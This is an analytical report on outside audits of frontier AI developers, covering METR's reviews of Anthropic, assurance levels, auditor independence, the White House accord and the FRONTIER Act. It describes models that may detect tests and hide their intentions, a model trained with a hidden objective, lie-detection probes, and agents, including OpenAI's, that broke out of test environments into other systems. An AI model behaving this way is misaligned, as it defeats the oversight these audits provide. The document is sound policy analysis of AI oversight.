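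Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

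Anthropic prepared changes to the text, which METR covered in a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The corrections made the account of the survey more accurate, but neither review mentions any change to Anthropic's risk rating or its use of the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

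These reviews deserve very different amounts of trust, but a reader can't tell how much from the statement "METR agrees that the risk is low" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much an audit can establish. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors and mostly examine one system to audits that take less for granted and cover the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use.

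Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches AI agents that try to get round restrictions. The examples in this table apply the general definitions to that claim:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with much reliance on the company | Auditors try to evade the monitoring of one product, and accept the company's description of how it is set up |
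| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a view of company-wide risks | Auditors also read incident records, interview staff and look for internal uses that nobody monitors |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions about the company's evidence | Auditors check independently that the records are complete, for instance by comparing them with the computing power used |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Auditors would find out if managers had hidden a model or forged the records |

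Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 impossible for now, because neither the technology nor the organisations are ready. METR's October review relied on one company document, so it fell well short of AAL-2. The six-person team has the kind of access that AAL-2 requires, but it would also have to examine enough of the company.

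The levels measure how much the auditor can know. The public may be able to check much less, because an auditor might reach AAL-2 and then have to redact most of her reasons. Readers could learn from a published level how thorough the work was, as long as they trusted whoever assigned it. Seven of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo or the certification start-up AIUC, all of which could gain work if developers adopted the scheme. This doesn't make the levels wrong, but it is a reason to let another body decide which audits meet them.

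### What outputs alone can't show

Black-box access is a particular problem with models that may recognise a test and behave better because of it. A safe model and a model that hides its intentions during tests could give identical answers. More questions won't separate them:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid n\text{ passes})}{P(\text{hiding}\mid n\text{ passes})}=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{hiding})}\times\left(\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{hiding})}\right)^{n}$$

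If both models pass every test, the fraction in the large brackets stays at 1, even after a million tests, so the auditor is as unsure as when she started. She needs evidence on which the two models differ, such as how they behave when nothing indicates that they are being watched, or what happens inside them as they answer.

Experiments give some support to this argument. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. But in another study they cite, lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that used its answers.

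Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Outsiders who can query a model may be able to copy its abilities or extract its training data, and those with access to its internals can learn more. An evaluator that holds such secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

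### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who is refused access could make up for it with other resources. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and how much computing power she had. They used a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the audit, instead of a human auditor.

For each combination of the three resources, the researchers trained probes of several designs, tested them on cases not used in training, and kept the best score. They could then look for combinations that scored equally well. In a made-up example, if 100 queries without internal access gave the same accuracy as 40 with it, the auditor could make up for the lack of access with 60 more queries.

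They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Notice when a developer substitutes the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Internal access, especially to the layers nearest the input |
| Tell lies from honest replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

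The fairness result makes sense because the measure is a difference between two averages. As with the lender's approval rates, a larger sample makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance, while looking inside the model helps little.

Substitution is harder to detect from outputs because the reported score looks normal on its own. A lender might receive a test application from a Black applicant, but run a white applicant's details through the model and report that score. The model's early layers still carry much of the information about the input, which probably explains why they helped the probe detect the mismatch. A developer that could also forge the records of those layers would be harder to catch.

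Deeper access had diminishing returns for detecting lies. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, more access sometimes made the results worse, though larger probes still helped. One plausible reason is that a probe with more internal data can learn details peculiar to the lies in its training data.

These results weaken the assumption that an auditor always needs the deepest possible access, but they come from much simpler cases than a frontier audit. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data. Goyal and colleagues measured computing power by the size of the probe, which is a poor guide to how much computing power it takes to run an AI agent for days to see what it does. They also had the right answers to train their probes on, while an auditor looking for deception in a new model has no reliable collection of its lies.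 Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the scores are minimums.

Still, the study gives regulators a reason to ask what an audit is for before they decide what the auditor may see. A developer could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead of its model's internals, but that would be much less useful to someone checking whether the developer was cheating. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of METR's new team that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

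### How independent is METR?

Developers don't fund METR, so it would not lose revenue by giving Anthropic a bad review. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needs developers to let it use unreleased models, and they have also provided free access and computing credits. A developer that disliked a review could offer less next time.

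Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial requirements, but an organisation that studies unreleased models can hardly avoid some operational dependence on the few companies that make them. Factories in Gujarat influenced their auditors by choosing and dismissing them as well as by paying them, and AI developers can still choose and dismiss METR.

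Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw, and that under such a rule METR might have to withdraw altogether.

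Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that she was investigating her husband's organisation, but readers still have to trust that nobody was discussing the appointment before the investigation ended.

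AI companies and safety officials also defend the movement of staff in general, saying that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. That is a good argument for hiring them, but it doesn't rule out precautions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

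The political criticism is that some METR staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi also found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the top companies. An evaluator who worries about AI catastrophe might exaggerate a model's dangers, while one with friends at the company might play them down.

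METR's published work doesn't clearly support either complaint. It agreed that the risk was low but called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which is hard to explain if METR was determined either to raise the alarm or to please the company. But a few published conclusions can't show what the reviewers chose not to investigate. Readers could resolve more of these questions if they could see the evidence, which is one of Cotra's reasons for publishing it.

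The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. A commercial contractor may have no ties to effective altruism but will usually want to be hired again. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models, but competitors have an interest in finding fault and learning secrets. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which at least makes it less dependent on one group's judgement.

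Gyges's strongest objections would apply to any of these reviewers. Anthropic needed automated searches to get through 481 million transcripts, so six people examining the company will have to rely on AI tools or on Anthropic's help in deciding where to look. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor.

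## The White House accord and proposed audit laws for advanced models

The main national attempt in the United States to make outside audits of frontier developers routine is a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

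### Four layers on one page

The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
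2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The passage on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

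The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). According to the accord's text, governments may eventually want to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

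In early December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan points out that none of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

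The order of these steps is awkward because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably use as criteria. A company could meet the December deadline with a contract that leaves the audit's scope to be decided later, and then write the standards itself.

### Who counts as independent

The accord's third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", so one company might commission a full audit and another a set of tests. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. She asks what happens when an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. She proposes minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent quality checks on the assessors.

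Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so rules like these could help it against competitors without accreditation. However, she thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and people trained in assurance, and she doesn't claim that accreditation is enough.

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI models, has also published its own minimum conditions for independence, called AEF-1. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting work and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of their organisation, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

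Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an organisation that evaluates AI. Their father's charity funds the evaluation organisation, and the father has been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

A longer disclosure form would reveal most of these ties, but evaluators would still fear losing future invitations if they write a harsh report. Bak-Coleman lists this fear as another gap, and no code of conduct for evaluators can fix it while the developer decides whom to invite back.

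Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the December timetable mentions a duty to publish the auditor's report, or even its conclusion. The auditor reports a bad finding to the board committee. If the committee thinks the auditor is wrong, nobody outside the company has a role in settling the dispute, and the public may never hear of it.

### Three state laws, one audit duty

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. The coalition, an advocacy group, commented on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills. Only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

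Illinois's SB 315 requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to update it and undergo an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Under one law, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will write standards for them. Another, AB 1405, sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, required audits although the city had no list of approved auditors. California's approach should keep out some careless firms, but until the state also requires audits, developers can avoid strict auditors by not commissioning an audit.

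Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written two versions of a national law. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. A commission of House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

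In July, lawmakers turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill has three sponsors from each party. OpenAI, one of the companies it would regulate, supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

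The FRONTIER Act separates two questions that the June draft gave to the same auditor. In an annual audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows its own published framework. In a continuing assessment, a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO) judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. For example, if a framework requires a yearly test of whether models can help with biological weapons, a developer that runs the test on time passes the annual audit, even if its models change every month. Only the IVO would have to decide whether one test a year is enough.

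| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: continuing assessment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signing the accord | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
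| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licence | None | None, but the auditor must show competence | Federal | Federal |
| Access | Not defined | Not defined in the sponsors' summary | Unredacted material and records at any time | Unredacted material, records, staff and systems on request |
| Publication | None promised | Redacted report | Report goes to the government | Report goes to the government, which publishes only combined findings |
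| Sanction | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus possible emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Status | Auditors to be hired by 31 December 2026 | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took over the frontier part |

Both bills apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's penalties and emergency powers, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's committee history. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

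The developer chooses the auditor in all four arrangements in the table, so they all produce second-party audits. The FRONTIER Act forbids the developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer may pay the auditor for its services. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

### What changed between June and July

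Under the FRONTIER Act's new financial thresholds, a start-up that has raised and spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million over three years would need an annual audit. Its revenue would have been too low for the draft to require one. However, the draft required a licensed assessment of every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the FRONTIER Act requires one only for the very largest developers.

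The computing threshold could miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The bill lets a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, raise the threshold but not lower it. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, and engineers then learn to produce an equally capable one with a third of the computing power. The new model would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ calculations, so it would fall outside the framework and the audit despite being just as dangerous. The bill requires the official to take such efficiency gains into account, which makes little sense when the threshold can only go up.

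July's bill, the FRONTIER Act, lets an auditor keep its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, provided that it reported the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the developer failed to act. Under the draft, the auditor would have lost its licence even if the developer had ignored its warning. The change gives auditors good reason to put suspected problems in writing. They may also protect themselves by listing every fault they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

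The FRONTIER Act also requires an IVO to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by finding again that the risk exists. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

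In the draft, by contrast, the auditor had seven days to refer such a case to the attorney general, who could seek fines or a court order making the developer comply with the audit rules.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

IVOs would judge each developer against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

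In its simplest form, the test is

$$B > p \times L$$

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. Take a model worth $10 billion to society and a possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the developer puts the risk at 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. If a reviewer can say only that the risk is below 2%, the expected loss could be almost $20 billion and the model could fail. The IVO can't give an answer until somebody narrows the range, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest how hard that is.

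The benefits may be just as hard to estimate. An IVO would have to judge how much a new model will help medicine or business, which safety evaluators don't normally study, and the developer will have the most optimistic figures. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A model could pass because it makes its customers $20 billion richer while exposing everybody else to an expected loss of $15 billion.

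A stricter rule, such as a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of catastrophe, would require evidence that nobody can yet produce, so auditors might have to fail every developer. The benefit test lets auditors consider whether a model helps to prevent disasters. But auditors and developers could argue about it endlessly, and the government may have to add firmer limits in its regulations.

### A single testing body

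In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

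One tester for the whole industry would prevent developers from looking for a more lenient one. It could also compare models directly, because it would give them all the same tests. But if the industry paid for the body and helped to run it, developers would collectively have a say over their examiners, as each developer does individually now. FINRA's power over brokers comes from the law, and if an AI testing body lacked similar backing, a developer that failed a test could leave.

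Testing before release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to such cases because it requires a developer's framework to cover decisions about using models internally.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose. Government tests, such as those of Britain's AI Security Institute, are an exception. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would remove evaluators' financial tie to the companies and allow several competing methods, whereas a single testing body could miss problems, with no second tester to catch them.

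### Measuring the accord and the FRONTIER Act

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right people outside the company, a duty to fix the faults, and a clear division of responsibilities.

The accord is weak on measurement because the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they would be writing the criteria for their own audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO has to submit its benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and the under secretary must find every part of its plan adequate. The government also has to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days. Two licensed IVOs could still use benchmarks of different difficulty, and a developer could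 choose the IVO with the easier ones.

The accord and the bill differ most in who receives the auditor's findings. Under the accord, the findings go no further than the board. The bill also sends them to federal officials, lets state attorneys general request reports and sue over violations, and gives the public a redacted version of the annual audit.

Neither arrangement imposes a fully convincing duty to fix faults. The accord leaves repairs to the company and its directors. The FRONTIER Act has strong powers, but the secretary can stop a model only if catastrophe is imminent. If an IVO found that a developer's monitoring missed a third of its agents' attempts to get round restrictions, the fault would be serious, but the IVO might be unable to show that catastrophe was imminent. The bill leaves the rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory to later regulations, so its effect on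 ordinary faults will depend on how strict those regulations are.

The bill divides responsibilities more clearly than the accord. An IVO may pass specialised work to a subcontractor but remains responsible for the result, and only the secretary can issue an emergency order. The accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems, but doesn't say who decides whether a disputed finding is a problem. By Bogen's tests, the accord mostly helps companies learn about their own weaknesses, while the FRONTIER Act would make them answer to outsiders, at least for the most extreme risks.

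The bill would do little about harms other than catastrophes. A model that helps employers discriminate would fall outside its definition of catastrophe, no matter how many applicants it affected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment can neglect the harms that most affect people, and cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a requirement too narrow to change much.

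### Are the methods ready?

The most serious argument against compulsory audits is that nobody yet knows how to do them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law could make weak tests seem more precise than they are, and developers might then train their models to pass them. Giving assessors more access won't solve this by itself, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

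Supporters of a mandate can answer that the FRONTIER Act doesn't fix the tests in law. IVOs have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the government must revoke their licences if the methods become obsolete. The objection is also weaker against the annual audit, because an auditor doesn't need a reliable test for deception to find out whether a developer ran the checks it promised or reported an incident on time.

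Legislators may learn very little by waiting for the voluntary audits under the accord, as opponents could propose, because the companies have promised neither publication nor a finishing date. Waiting would be sensible if the auditors published their methods and results. Illinois's compulsory audits are likely to be more informative, unless a federal law ends them first.

### Costs and leaks

Desai worries that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would largely prevent this. Companies below the $1 billion threshold for AI spending would need no audit, although any company that had trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on each new one. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three would equal 1.5% of the AI spending of a company that had just reached the threshold.

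Small auditors may find it harder to get a licence. An applicant must submit a detailed plan, prove its staff's technical qualifications and disclose its funding sources. A large consultancy can meet these requirements more easily than a group of researchers, but its other business with technology companies could make it harder to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence. If only two or three organisations qualified, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence even for bad work.

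Outsiders with access to unreleased models and security records can also leak them or, like METR, become targets for thieves. The draft let developers impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors, but only rules narrowly designed to protect the developers' secrets. Auditors also had to disclose in their reports any important limit on their access. This is a reasonable compromise, because readers who know what an auditor could not see can give the conclusion less weight.

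However, that reader would usually have been a government official, because the draft exempted audit reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is necessary when a report explains how to defeat a safeguard, but a complete exemption would also have covered reports that contained nothing dangerous but would embarrass a developer.

### Could an audit law protect the companies?

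The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It could do this, for example, by replacing stronger laws. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Both the ban and the audit duty would then have expired. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower in subject. It stops states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but leaves them free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children.

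The sponsors say in their summary that the ban is aimed at laws like Illinois's SB 315 and similar ones in California and New York, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. In Illinois, an annual audit required by federal law would probably replace one that the state already requires.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Without one, a developer would have to pay for several audits of the same models against slightly different criteria, and the few qualified auditors would have less time for each. That is a good argument for accepting one audit in every state, but it doesn't explain why a state shouldn't be able to ask for more if the federal audit proves too weak.

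The June draft also limited auditors' liability. If a licensed auditor approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue her only for death or serious injury, not for property damage, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputations on their work, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. Under the draft, a careless auditor could still lose her licence and her reputation, but she would not owe victims damages.

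The best argument for immunity is that auditors might otherwise refuse the work. A firm that earns $20 million a year can't pay a $1 billion claim, and may not find an insurer to cover it. Congress could instead cap the auditor's liability, for instance at three years' revenue. The firm would then know the most it could owe, but it could still lose $60 million if it approved a dangerous model without examining it properly. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions neither immunity nor a cap.
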